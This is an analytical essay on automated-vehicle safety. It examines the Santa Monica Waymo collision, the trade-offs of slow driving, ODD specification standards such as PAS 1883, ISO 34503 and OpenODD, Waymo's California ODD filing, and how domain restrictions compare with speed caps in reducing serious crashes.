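Planning and decision errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely, contributed to about 40% of all the crashes. Automation prevents these errors only if developers put safety ahead of riders' preferences, including for speed. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group with industry members, objected that automated cars would obey traffic law by design, and calculated from the same data that such cars could prevent 72% of crashes.

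The two figures differ mainly because each side made different assumptions about how the cars would be programmed, and neither comes from automated cars in traffic. The industry group is probably right that the lower figure is too pessimistic for a car that never breaks the speed limit. But many of the errors in the IIHS study were cases of driving too fast for the conditions, which a driver can do while obeying the posted limit.

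### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* summarises what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, published on 3 March. The empty car had just let a passenger out in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where the girl was crossing mid-block.

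A Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a Santa Monica elementary school after she came out from behind a double-parked SUV. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car braked hard from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The child's injuries were minor.

Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so on these figures the machine's faster reaction mattered. However, the comparison starts both drivers at 17 mph, so it doesn't show whether a careful human would have driven that fast past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time.

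NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings. The notice opening the investigation mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026).

The speed limit in the school zone was 15 mph (24 km/h). Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably exceeding it moments before the crash. The NTSB places the collision about 12 metres north of a zone boundary, so the 15 mph limit may no longer have applied at the point of impact.

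The difference of 2 mph could have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. For the Waymo car, it fell from 289 (17²) to 36 (6²), a drop of 253. Since 15² is only 225, a car that began to brake at the same point and equally hard, but from 15 mph, would have stopped before it reached the girl. This is a rough calculation from rounded speeds, and a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when she would have been somewhere else.

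Even if the car had not braked at all, its low speed would have protected her, because an impact at 27 km/h carries a risk of death below 5% on the pooled curve. If it had been travelling at 50 km/h, with a half-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s², it would have hit her at nearly full speed. Rizzi and colleagues' limit for cars beside parked vehicles is about a quarter of the Waymo's actual speed.

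The NTSB's preliminary findings describe the sequence of events, but in March the agency was still examining how automated systems anticipate sudden pedestrian movements, particularly in school zones. A car can slow down for children it has not yet detected only if its software uses the school, the time of day and the double-parked cars to predict that children may appear, so faster reactions alone are not enough.

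### What slow driving costs

A vehicle that is much slower than the traffic around it can cause crashes. On a free-flowing motorway, a driver at 130 km/h who overlooks a car at 60 km/h hits it at a closing speed of 70 km/h. This is a strong argument against a low cap on fast roads, but a weaker one against low caps in general. European motorways already mix cars with lorries whose limiters hold them to 90 km/h, and an ODD can keep a slow vehicle off motorways or, as the first version of Regulation 157 in effect did, confine it to traffic jams.

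Speed differences are smaller in a city. If a car at 50 km/h runs into the back of an identical one at 30 km/h, each has a delta-V of only 10 km/h. More such crashes would be a nuisance, but under Vision Zero more minor collisions are acceptable if fewer people die, as at roundabouts. A motorcyclist has less protection and might still be badly hurt.

The UN's new rules for ADS also prohibit unreasonable disruption to traffic. British revisions to the draft guidance clarify that ordinary interactions remain acceptable even when other road users have to adjust their speed, for instance when a vehicle joins from a slip road (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It remains a matter of judgement how far this protects a car that drives at walking pace past a long row of parked vehicles.

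Rear-end crashes also happen when an automated vehicle brakes harder than the driver behind expects. A lower speed helps because the vehicle can stop gently in a shorter distance. With a half-second reaction and gentle braking at 2 m/s², a car stops from 30 km/h in about 22 metres, well under half the distance it needs from 50 km/h. Regulation 157 also requires a minimum gap to the vehicle in front, which is 1.6 seconds for a car at 60 km/h. If another driver cuts in, the system must restore the gap without harsh braking unless there is an emergency.

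Hard braking can also injure the people inside. In February 2020 an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, made an emergency stop from 7.1 mph (11 km/h), and a passenger fell from her seat. NHTSA suspended passenger service on the company's shuttles in ten states. The speed cap kept the shuttle slow enough to protect most pedestrians, but it did little for a passenger without a seat belt. EasyMile responded by adding seat belts, which do not suit a bus with standing passengers.

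The largest drawback is lost mobility. At 7 km/h, a car takes 103 seconds to pass 200 metres of parked vehicles, compared with 24 seconds at 30 km/h and 14 seconds at 50 km/h. A few such stretches would add several minutes to a short taxi ride, and a passenger who finds that too slow may choose a human-driven car that passes the same parked vehicles at 50 km/h.

Lie and colleagues therefore regard full automation as more of a problem for mobility or comfort than for safety. They suggest special infrastructure for automated vehicles, or closing some areas to human drivers so that all traffic moves at the same low speed. Sensors outside the car could help it detect what is behind obstacles, but Lie and colleagues doubt such sensors are reliable enough for decisions on which lives depend. They point out that a human driver with modern safety technology could be as safe as a fully automated car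 if both faced the same restrictions on speed, distance and fitness to drive. Part of the benefit that people attribute to automation would then come from slower driving, which a city could also require of human drivers.

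## How is an operational design domain written down?

A full description of an operational design domain (ODD) covers speed caps, roads, junctions, weather, light, other traffic and anything else that might cause the automated driving system (ADS) to fail. To write one, engineers need a list of conditions that everyone defines in the same way, and a grammar for stating which of them the system can handle. Official lists date from 2018, but the first full release of a machine-readable standard came in 2025.

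### Agreeing on the list

An early list appeared in a 2018 US Department of Transportation framework for testing automated driving, by Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka. The list has six categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones.

Two years later the British Standards Institution (BSI) published a specification known as PAS 1883. Its technical author, Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, reduced the top level to three groups:

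- **Scenery:** whatever stays in place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, school zones and roadworks.
- **Environmental conditions:** weather, fog, smoke, light and the quality of radio and positioning signals.
- **Dynamic elements:** other traffic, and the automated vehicle itself, including its speed.

The specification is most useful for its units and thresholds. Rain is light below 2.5 mm per hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50, and above 100 it counts as a cloudburst. Anyone who gives a rainfall figure must also state the period and area it averages over. Snow is light if visibility exceeds a kilometre, and conditions count as night below 1 lux.

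ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), kept the three groups and added detail, for example on ports, freight centres and blurred lane markings. It also sets requirements for the format of the description, which PAS 1883 had left out. BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to the ISO standard, removed what ISO had superseded, and published the new version in March 2025. The new version shows how to describe wind and rain in space and time, and adds types of motor vehicle and of vulnerable road user to the list. The ISO standard is still in its first edition.

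AVSC (2020), a US industry consortium whose members included Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, recommends starting from a map instead. The developer chooses a road network, records its features, tests the ADS there to find out what the system must avoid, and then writes the description. AVSC distrusts road classes because engineers apply labels such as "minor arterial" inconsistently. On a named network, they can look up every blind turn, school zone and flood-prone spot, as well as the angle of the sun at a given hour. However, a reader can learn little from such a description about how the system would cope in another city.

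NIST, the US institute for standards and measurement, regards the ODD as a way for manufacturers to express what they designed a vehicle for. It also wanted a description that engineers could calculate with, so *Automated Driving System Safety Measurement Part 1* (Griffor, Wollman and Greer, 2021) added the operating envelope specification. According to NIST, this is a structured description of the driving environment that supports calculations of how a vehicle will perform there. For example, engineers can put a measured level of grip into the stopping-distance formula, but not the words "wet road". A later NIST report, *Feature Description for Assessing Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Griffor, Hajjaj and colleagues, 2024), combines this specification with the ODD, the SAE levels and a measurable account of how the vehicle should behave.

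### Allowed, excluded, or allowed only in combination

The simplest format is a checklist. In an example from PAS 1883, motorways are marked "yes" and minor roads "no", and the road must have at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide. Khastgir points out that such a checklist may miss dependencies, as when a system can use motorways only in dry weather. PAS 1883 therefore repeats the example in standardised sentences, ending with an exception that bans motorways in rain. In ISO's example of a dependency, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry and up to 40 km/h when it rains.

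An operational design domain written in sentences can contain mistakes that an engineer will correct without thinking but a simulator will not. The PAS 1883 example allows curves with a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which literally means bends with a radius under two millimetres. Khastgir presumably meant the curvature, so that the radius must exceed 500 metres.

OpenODD is the main attempt at a format that computers can process. ASAM (2025), an association of car manufacturers, suppliers and research institutes, released version 1.0.0 in April 2025. OpenODD consists of a data model and instructions for writing an ODD as a spreadsheet, in a test-scenario language, or in YAML, a plain-text format of indented lists. Users can convert a description from one of these forms to another.

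The idea behind it comes from an earlier concept paper in which ASAM compares an ODD to a database query. The ODD consists of every possible combination of road, weather, speed and so on that satisfies the rules. With rules in this form, a test engineer can check whether a planned test lies inside the domain or whether two rules contradict each other. A data scientist can see which tests a new version of the ODD has added or removed.

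Rafie, Schindler and Rausch (2025), in *VeriODD*, built a tool that runs such checks. Their example is a parking assistant with two rules:

1. The parking area must be longer than 12 metres and curved.
2. The ground must not be covered by a puddle or snow while the parking place is on the hard shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane.

The tool translates the rules and a description of the current situation into logic, and a solver checks whether they are compatible. A curved, snow-covered area of 13 metres on the shoulder fails the check. The same snow away from the shoulder would pass, because the second rule excludes only the combination of snow and shoulder. If an engineer wanted to exclude snow everywhere but wrote "and" instead of "or", the tool would give no warning, because the rules would still be consistent.

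Getting the rules right is a harder problem than computing time, which is unlikely to be the obstacle. Rafie and colleagues checked up to 5,000 situations against an ODD with 1,000 variables, and the time rose roughly in proportion to the number of situations.

### Conditions that nobody listed

Every ODD leaves something out, so a format needs a default for conditions the description does not mention. A permissive default puts them inside the domain, and a restrictive default puts them outside. ASAM illustrates the difference with a blank ODD, which permits everything under a permissive default and nothing under a restrictive one. In another ASAM example, if the list of conditions includes lanes narrower than two metres and a permissive ODD does not mention lane width, the developer has in effect declared that an ordinary car can drive down a lane 1.5 metres wide.

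Two rules in ISO 34503 work like permissive defaults on a smaller scale. A developer who lists a general condition accepts all the more specific ones beneath it, so "rain" without a qualifier includes a cloudburst. Listing a zone also includes everything inside it that the developer doesn't explicitly exclude. The rules are a reasonable way to hold manufacturers accountable, because a manufacturer whose system copes only with light rain has to say so, but they are less reassuring as a safety measure, because forgetting a qualifier or an exclusion enlarges the domain.

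Some descriptions have no default for conditions they don't list. AVSC's sample ODD for downtown Detroit has one column for conditions explicitly within the domain and another for those explicitly outside it. Light rain is in the first column, mist and the densest fog are in the second, and heavy rain is in neither. Most readers would guess that heavy rain is outside the domain, but a computer needs a rule to classify it.

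A restrictive default is safer because an omission then prevents a trip instead of exposing people to a risk that nobody has examined. However, the vehicle may have to stop for harmless things that the developer forgot to mention. A restrictive default also depends on the vehicle having data about its surroundings. In the parking example, the solver tests whether the rules *can* be true. If the description of the situation omits the state of the ground, the solver may fill in any surface that satisfies the rules and accept the situation. Missing data then has the same effect as a permissive default, even if the developer chose a restrictive one.

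Neither default helps with something the taxonomy leaves out. If it had no entry for smoke, for example, no rule written in its terms could distinguish a smoke-filled street from a clear one. ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can list every attribute, and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to the taxonomy it uses.

### The domain on paper and the actual street

People often use "ODD" for three different things: what a system can handle, the place where it will work, and the conditions around it at this moment. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, separates them with some simple set theory. Suppose that n attributes describe the world, and that D₁ is the set of values the first can take, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. The operational domain (OD) is then every possible combination of values:

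OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

With three types of road, and pedestrians either present or absent, the operational domain has six elements. An ODD specification, written Spec, is a list of statements joined by "and", such as "the road is a motorway" and "there are no pedestrians". The ODD is the part of the operational domain for which they are all true:

ODD = {x in OD : Spec(x) is true}

The current operational domain is the single combination that holds where the vehicle is now. The vehicle is inside its ODD if that combination makes the specification true.

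Shakeri treats the list of attributes as a description of the world, and the ODD as specific to one system and subject to change whenever engineers change its sensors. Shakeri therefore considers "ODD taxonomy", the usual name for the lists in PAS 1883 and ISO 34503, a misnomer. The distinction between the domain and its specification is more important in practice, because the specification can differ from the domain it is meant to describe. Shakeri's own example contains a small mismatch. The description in words allows the system to drive at "up to" 60 km/h, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so it excludes a car travelling at exactly 60. The formula also does not guarantee that the system is safe throughout the set of conditions it defines, which has to be shown with evidence from tests.

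The place where a vehicle is deployed needs its own description. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), from the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, calls this the target operating domain. It describes the ODD as the design intent and the target domain as "the deployment reality", and proposes that the target domain include the specific location. If a shuttle designed for light rain is deployed in a town with regular downpours, those downpours belong to the target domain even if the ODD doesn't cover them.

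ISO uses nearly the same term, target operational domain, but is inconsistent about how it relates to the ODD. In a single clause, ISO expects both that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD and that the ODD will generally include the whole target domain. Either situation is possible. If the ODD covers every condition that can occur in the town, the shuttle can run all year. If it doesn't, the operator needs a way to deal with the remaining conditions, and ISO asks for extra safety measures.

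### A worked example: a shuttle at 25 km/h

PAS 1883 reprints the ODD of the Capri project's trial vehicles in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, both as a checklist and in sentences. The ODD allowed the vehicles to drive only in space shared with pedestrians and cyclists, in wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm per hour. It excluded ice, floods and potholes. The checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the version in sentences allows both without mentioning depth. Neither version gives the vehicles' speed, although PAS 1883 makes speed an attribute and the vehicles drove among pedestrians.

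The table below gives the ODD for a similar but imaginary campus shuttle. It is restrictive by default, so anything the table does not list is outside the ODD.

| Attribute | Inside the domain |
|---|---|
| Area | One mapped loop on the campus |
| Road type | Shared space, and minor roads with a 30 km/h limit |
| Junctions | T-junctions and mini-roundabouts without traffic lights |
| Surface | Asphalt or paving, dry or wet |
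| Rain | Up to 7.6 mm per hour, averaged over one minute |
| Wind | Up to 13.8 m/s, averaged over ten minutes |
| Visibility in fog | At least 100 m |
| Light | Day, or night where the street lights are working |
| Other traffic | Cars, cyclists, pedestrians and animals |
| Shuttle's speed | Up to 25 km/h, but 10 in shared space and 15 in rain above 2.5 mm per hour |

Suppose the shuttle is driving at 22 km/h along a minor road on a clear, dry morning, with a cyclist ahead. These conditions satisfy every entry, so the shuttle is inside its domain.

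An hour later it is raining at 4 mm per hour, and the shuttle is still doing 22 km/h. The rain is within its range and the speed is within its general range, so a plain checklist would pass both. But the shuttle is outside its domain because the condition in the last row fails. It gets back inside by slowing to 15 km/h. Speed is unusual among the attributes because the vehicle can control it, unlike the rain or the type of road.

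On a dry October afternoon, the shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h when it reaches a stretch covered with fallen leaves. PAS 1883 treats leaves as surface contamination, which the table does not list, so the shuttle is outside its domain. With a permissive default, it would have been inside. If the leaves reduce the possible deceleration from 5 to 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 10.5 metres to stop instead of 5.9, assuming a half-second reaction. Whether its sensors would recognise the leaves is a separate problem.

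### Waymo's filing in California

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to the California Public Utilities Commission in January, contains the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved on 21 November 2025. This ODD is hardly longer than the shuttle's but rules out far less. The cars may use freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all hours and on roads with any speed limit. They may drive in all rain and fog, and the only weather the filing excludes for driverless cars is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". A map limits the cars to parts of Northern and Southern California, an area that the November approval extended to places including Sacramento and San Diego.

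Several entries in the filing are loose compared with the standards. Under PAS 1883, "all rain" includes cloudbursts, and the filing gives no threshold for "widespread". It also sets no maximum speed for the car. Waymo says its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, but this describes their behaviour and doesn't set a limit. The filing doesn't mention flooded roads, which PAS 1883 lists separately from rain.

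A further entry, "Dynamic Operating Parameters", accounts for some of this looseness. Waymo may restrict some or all of its cars at certain times of day, near certain road features or in certain weather, and may also change the area in which they drive. The company makes these adjustments itself, so it could, for instance, keep its cars away from a flood-prone underpass during a storm without first amending the filing. If a car encounters conditions outside its parameters, the ADS is designed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition.

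The filed ODD is therefore an outer boundary, and on a given night the cars may be working within a much narrower one. This has a clear safety advantage, because Waymo can react to a new hazard faster than any approval process could. But the letter gives examples of possible restrictions without listing those in force, so an outsider can't tell from it whether the cars drove through last week's fog or waited for it to lift. Waymo can presumably relax a restriction just as easily within the filed boundary, although it says it completes a thorough validation process before driverless operation in any new area.

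The shuttle's ODD shapes the environment roughly as a road designer would, by keeping the vehicle on slow streets and in good conditions. Apart from its map and its exclusion of snow and ice, Waymo's ODD is mostly a declaration of what the company believes its system can handle. Both are valid ODDs, so knowing that a vehicle has one tells us very little about how much protection the choice of environment provides.

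### What the taxonomies leave out

None of these lists has an attribute for crash severity. If someone raised the shuttle's top speed from 25 to 50 km/h, a pedestrian hit at the higher speed would be several times as likely to die, but the table would still be a well-formed ODD and a solver would detect no error in it.

PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 already have entries that a severity rule could use, covering divided and undivided roads, barriers at the road's edge, the kinds of road user present and the vehicle's speed. A developer could use conditional statements to write Tingvall and Haworth's speed limits for each type of collision into an ODD, but the formats don't require it. Both standards also give all attributes equal importance, so a median barrier ranks no higher than cloud cover.

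Many conditions also vary by degree, but an ODD has a sharp boundary. ASAM wants its language to classify every uncertain or fuzzy case as "in" or "out". The shuttle's ODD includes rain of 7.6 mm per hour and excludes 7.7, although the performance of its sensors and software doesn't change at that point. The measurement is uncertain too. According to Khastgir, rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so the rate at the vehicle may be well above the average used in the ODD. ISO allows qualifiers such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", and AVSC tells developers to leave a margin for measurement error. Both make the boundary more practical, although it is still abrupt.

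Some of the categories fit people better than machines. Snow is measured by visibility, which depends on human sight, and the same fog can affect sensors differently depending on their wavelength. In an ODD, "moderate rain" stands for the degree to which rain obscures the sensors; AVSC says it does not mean that the ADS monitors rainfall. The phrase gives people a rough idea of when the service will be available. That is reasonable for passengers but of little use to an investigator trying to establish whether a car was inside its domain when it crashed, and AVSC warns that many of its terms may not suit such an analysis.

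Finally, the number of combinations grows fast as attributes are added. PAS 1883 has seven types of drivable area, thirteen bands of wind, five bands of rain plus dry weather, and three levels of light. These four attributes alone give 1,638 combinations, and ten attributes with five values each would give almost ten million. A solver can quickly check any combination against the rules, but it cannot determine whether the vehicle would drive safely under those conditions. Khastgir advises developers to consider combinations such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, and leaves them to decide which ones matter.

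A small domain reduces this problem more than a better format does. The shuttle's loop has few enough junctions that engineers can visit each one in different weather. Nobody can do that for every road on Waymo's map of California, so the safety case there has to rely on testing a sample of places and assuming the system will do about as well elsewhere. AVSC adds that outsiders cannot work out a vehicle's complete ODD by testing it, which leaves regulators and road operators dependent on the manufacturer's description.

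## Does a domain restriction avoid danger or limit harm?

Most restrictions in an operational design domain (ODD) prevent crashes by keeping a vehicle away from places and conditions it handles badly. Only a few, such as a low speed limit, make the remaining crashes less severe. The difference matters most when a restriction fails, because a rule against driving in fog gives no protection once the car is in fog, while a low speed protects people wherever the car is.

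### Exposure, risk and consequence

The Swedish researcher behind the power model of speed also set out a simple way to sort safety measures. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, writes the expected number of people injured on the roads as a product of three factors:

injured = exposure × (accidents / exposure) × (injured / accidents)

Exposure is the amount of traffic, usually in vehicle or person kilometres. Risk is the number of accidents per kilometre, and consequence is the number of people injured per accident. Multiplying the three gives the total number of people injured by definition, because exposure and accidents cancel out. The equation shows which factors make the total high, and therefore what kind of measure could lower it.

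Nilsson's figures for male car drivers in Sweden in 1997–1999 illustrate this. Here risk is the number of injuries per kilometre, and consequence is the share of injured drivers who die. The last column is the product of the other three.

| Age | Million km a year | Injured per million km | Share of injured who die | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 2,307 | 0.584 | 2.4% | 32 |
| 45–54 | 8,855 | 0.112 | 3.0% | 30 |
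| 75 and over | 890 | 0.449 | 9.3% | 37 |

The three groups had similar numbers of deaths for different reasons. The youngest men had the most injuries per kilometre, the middle-aged men drove by far the most, and the oldest were much more likely to die of their injuries. Nilsson attributes the problem of elderly drivers largely to their greater vulnerability. A car that protects its occupants better in a crash might help them, but a night curfew for novices would not.

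Even specialists can overlook exposure. Nilsson sent 40 of them data on seven groups of road users and asked which group had the largest safety problem. Of the 20 who replied, 16 chose the group with the highest risk per kilometre, although other groups had more deaths. He found it remarkable that most had evidently ignored how far each group travelled.

Speed affects both how likely crashes are and how severe they are. In Nilsson's model, the number of injury accidents varies with the square of mean speed, and so does the fatal share of those accidents, so the number of fatal accidents varies with the fourth power. If mean speed falls from 50 to 40 km/h, injury accidents fall to 64% of their former number, the fatal share falls to 64% of its former level, and fatal accidents fall to 41% of their former number. These figures don't fully separate likelihood from severity, because a crash that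 becomes too gentle to injure anyone drops out of the injury statistics and looks like a crash avoided.

### Haddon's ten strategies

William Haddon Jr., a physician who led the US road safety regulator and later the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, argued that energy causes most injuries as a microbe causes an infection, and that a moving car carries mechanical energy much as a mosquito carries malaria. Prevention can therefore start with the energy and its carrier, before anyone has explained why somebody made a mistake.

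Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, a paper from 1980, lists ten strategies that he believed covered every possible way to reduce damage from any hazard. In paraphrase:

1. Do not create the hazard.
2. Create less of it, for example by reducing vehicle speeds.
3. Prevent its release.
4. Change how fast or where it is released, for example with brakes.
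5. Separate it in time or space from what it could damage.
6. Put a physical barrier in between.
7. Change its harmful qualities, for example by using roadside poles that break away.
8. Make people and structures more resistant.
9. Start to counter the damage already done, for example by rescuing people.
10. Repair and rehabilitate.

Most ODD restrictions work by separation. For example, a robotaxi that stays out of a school street at drop-off time is separated from the children in space and time. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, suggested giving cars and heavy lorries different hours or routes to keep them apart. This amounts to a domain restriction for human drivers. A speed cap uses the second strategy, reducing the energy itself.

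The two strategies are easy to combine, so a site manager would have little reason to choose between them. *Materials-Handling Hazard Controls* (Jensen, Patton and colleagues, 2005) applied Haddon's list to workplaces. It classified a device that limits a forklift's top speed near pedestrians as reducing the hazard, and a no-entry area beneath a crane's load as separation.

Haddon also distinguished active measures, which require people to keep doing something (such as boiling their drinking water), from passive ones, which don't (such as a purified public supply). *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) notes that most of his strategies favour passive changes to the environment, which are more likely to succeed because they don't rely on people's knowledge or consistent behaviour.

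An ODD is passive for a passenger, because the software blocks the trip without the passenger having to act. Many restrictions are still active for the automated driving system (ADS). A fog exclusion works only if the ADS or its operator detects the fog, perhaps with sensors that fog impairs. A speed cap needs only a working speed control, and a median barrier needs no action from the vehicle.

A measure can also work when nobody knows exactly what will go wrong. In Haddon's example of a fire at a chemical plant, evacuating the neighbours protects them even if no one has identified the fumes. A low speed similarly protects against perception errors that engineers haven't discovered. A narrow exclusion only covers a danger that somebody has already recognised and written into the ODD, but a broad one, such as keeping a shuttle on a single campus, can avoid many dangers elsewhere that nobody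 has listed.

### Sorting the restrictions

In Nilsson's own classification, the regulation of vehicle traffic affects exposure, vehicle speed limits affect risk and consequence, and median barriers affect consequence. Extending this to the usual contents of an ODD gives:

| Restriction | Main factor it changes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence | Exposure to difficult places | Accurate positioning |
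| No driving in heavy rain or snow | Exposure to difficult weather | A forecast or detection |
| Daylight only | Exposure to darkness | A clock |
| Only streets with a detailed map | Crash risk | An up-to-date map |
| Speed cap | Crash risk and consequence | Speed control |
| Only roads with a median barrier | Consequence | The barrier and accurate positioning |

A detailed map gives the ADS information about lanes, signals and crossings before its sensors can detect them, which should prevent some errors, but it does not make a crash less severe. Requiring such a map also acts as a geofence, because the vehicle has to stay off unmapped streets.

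Rules about barriers are unusual because they use the environment to limit harm. By choosing certain roads, the operator benefits from barriers that a road authority has already paid for. This is the closest an ODD comes to safe road design without lowering speed.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the factors interact. Suppose that 90% of an automated fleet's miles are easy, with one crash per million miles, of which 1% are serious. The other 10% are hard, with ten crashes per million miles, of which 5% are serious. For every million miles in total, the expected number of serious crashes is:

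0.9 × 1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.009 + 0.050 = 0.059

The hard miles are a tenth of the driving but cause 85% of the serious crashes. The operator could exclude them, or it could impose a speed cap on all driving that makes crashes 60% less likely to be serious. It might also fail to enforce the exclusion perfectly, so that its cars still drive 5% of the hard miles by mistake. The results, per million miles that the fleet would have driven without restrictions, are:

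| Policy | Crashes | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 1.90 | 0.059 |
| Speed cap only | 1.90 | 0.024 |
| Hard miles excluded | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| Hard miles excluded, but 5% still driven | 0.95 | 0.0115 |
| The same, with the speed cap | 0.95 | 0.0046 |

On these numbers, exclusion alone works better than the cap alone as long as the cars drive less than about 29% of the hard miles by mistake. But when they drive even 5% of the hard miles by mistake, that 5% makes up about half a percent of the fleet's driving and accounts for 22% of its remaining serious crashes. The cap covers those miles too, which is why combining the two measures works much better than exclusion alone.

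The example understates the cap's benefit by leaving out any crashes that lower speeds would prevent. If the cap also prevented 30% of crashes, the figure for the cap alone would fall from 0.024 to 0.017.

The example also overstates the benefit of a speed cap, because some dangers don't shrink much with speed. In May 2026 NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) described a fault in which Waymo's cars, on higher-speed roads, might slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Slowing down reduces the energy of a collision, but it doesn't keep a car out of deep water. The right way to handle this kind of hazard is to exclude it from the domain, and Waymo first responded by restricting its domain further. It limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics, and The Next Web (2026) reports that it also tightened its weather limits and updated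 its maps.

Exclusion also makes the fleet's statistics look better. The restriction lowers the invented fleet's rate from 1.9 to 1.0 crashes per million miles, although the ADS drives no better than before. A fair comparison with human drivers would use the same kinds of miles for both.

### Trips that go elsewhere

People whose trips fall outside the ODD may still make them, often in a car with a human driver. Any crashes on those trips still happen, but they don't appear in the fleet's record. Nilsson complained that researchers seldom study how safety measures change exposure, and domain restrictions are a good example of why they should.

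Suppose human drivers take over all the hard miles in the invented example. If they have serious crashes there at the same rate as the ADS, the total for both kinds of driver is 0.059, the same as before the restriction. If their rate is half as high, the total falls to 0.034. If it is twice as high, the total rises to 0.109, and the restriction has made the roads more dangerous.

The cap displaces fewer trips than exclusion, though some passengers will switch to a faster car. Ignoring those passengers, exclusion results in fewer serious crashes across the whole road system than the cap only if the displaced trips cause less than 29% of the serious crashes that the ADS would have had on them. That could happen if human drivers are much safer than the ADS in those conditions, if people take a train, or if many of them stay at home.

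The answer depends on the type of restriction. A passenger can often wait half an hour for a cloudburst to pass, so a weather limit may delay a trip rather than shift it to another driver. Residents of a suburb excluded by a geofence have no such option, and most of them will presumably keep driving. Exclusions therefore look best for rare and temporary conditions, at least to a city that wants fewer deaths on all its roads, but an operator responsible only for its own cars has a reason to exclude more.

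Restrictions can also shift a fleet's trips from one kind of road to another. When Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, its cars kept driving on surface streets, as Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reported. A passenger who took the slower route passed more junctions and pedestrians than on the freeway. Whether that trip was safer depends on how the risks of the two routes compare.

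### Freeways

Freeways (motorways) have few crashes per mile, but those crashes involve a lot of energy. A car at 105 km/h has almost seven times the kinetic energy it has at 40 km/h. An ODD designed only to limit crash energy should exclude freeways.

Safe system reasoning leads to a different answer because it depends on which collisions are possible. The International Transport Forum calls motorways the safest category of roads. They have no crossing traffic and normally no pedestrians. Baker and Haddon noted that good barriers or wide medians reduce injury rates on fast freeways by making head-on collisions less likely.

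Swedish research supports this for people inside cars. The thesis *A safe road transport system* found that on roads with a poor safety rating, higher speed limits went with more severe crashes. On roads with a good rating, higher limits went with less severe crashes, mainly because the faster roads more often separated opposing traffic. None of the crashes studied on divided roads carried more than a 10% risk of serious or fatal injury. Only 5% of deaths on Swedish rural roads involved a sober, belted driver who kept to a reasonable speed on a divided road, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much driving meets all four conditions.

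Robotaxi companies nevertheless began on city streets and long excluded freeways. Waymo's November 2025 service was the first driverless freeway service in the United States, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*. The usual explanation, given in a report on Newswav, is that freeways have fewer complications such as pedestrians and intersections, but the high speed is thought to be the hardest part.

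The companies had good reasons to be cautious about freeways. At 105 km/h a car covers 29 metres a second, so it travels much farther during a delay in detection than it would in town. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there is a nuisance on a side street, but on a freeway a lorry close behind may hit the car. Serious freeway crashes are also rare per mile, so a developer needs a lot of driving to find out how often its system causes them.

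Nilsson's terms can express both views. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ADS has four crashes per million miles on city streets, 1% of them serious, and one crash per million miles on freeways. The freeway has fewer serious crashes per mile as long as fewer than 4% of its crashes are serious. Barriers and the absence of pedestrians keep that percentage down whoever is driving, so the Swedish evidence on severity should largely apply to automated cars. The low crash rate might not, because it was measured with human drivers, and an ADS may have trouble with situations that people find easy.

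The safe system case also depends on the road being in its normal state. Roadworks put people on foot next to fast traffic and can close lanes that the ADS plans to use, so the freeway no longer meets the conditions that made 100 km/h acceptable. Waymo's cars drove into several such roadworks in spring 2026. An ODD that allows only freeways with continuous barriers and no roadworks is much closer to safe system reasoning than one that allows all freeways, provided that the car or its operator can locate the roadworks.

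### The same fault in every car

Nilsson's equation gives an expected number of injuries, which doesn't show whether the harm is spread out or comes all at once. This seldom matters much for human drivers because most of them make their mistakes independently of one another, although fog or ice can cause a pile-up.

Cars that run the same software can share a fault, so their crashes may not be independent. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each have a one in a thousand chance of crashing on a given day, independent crashes would average one a day, and there would almost never be more than four. If every crash instead came from a single fault that some rare event triggers in all the cars at once, the fleet would have no crashes on 999 days out of 1,000 and 1,000 crashes on the other, which is the same average. Real fleets fall somewhere between these cases, because cars in different places rarely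 encounter the same trigger at the same moment.

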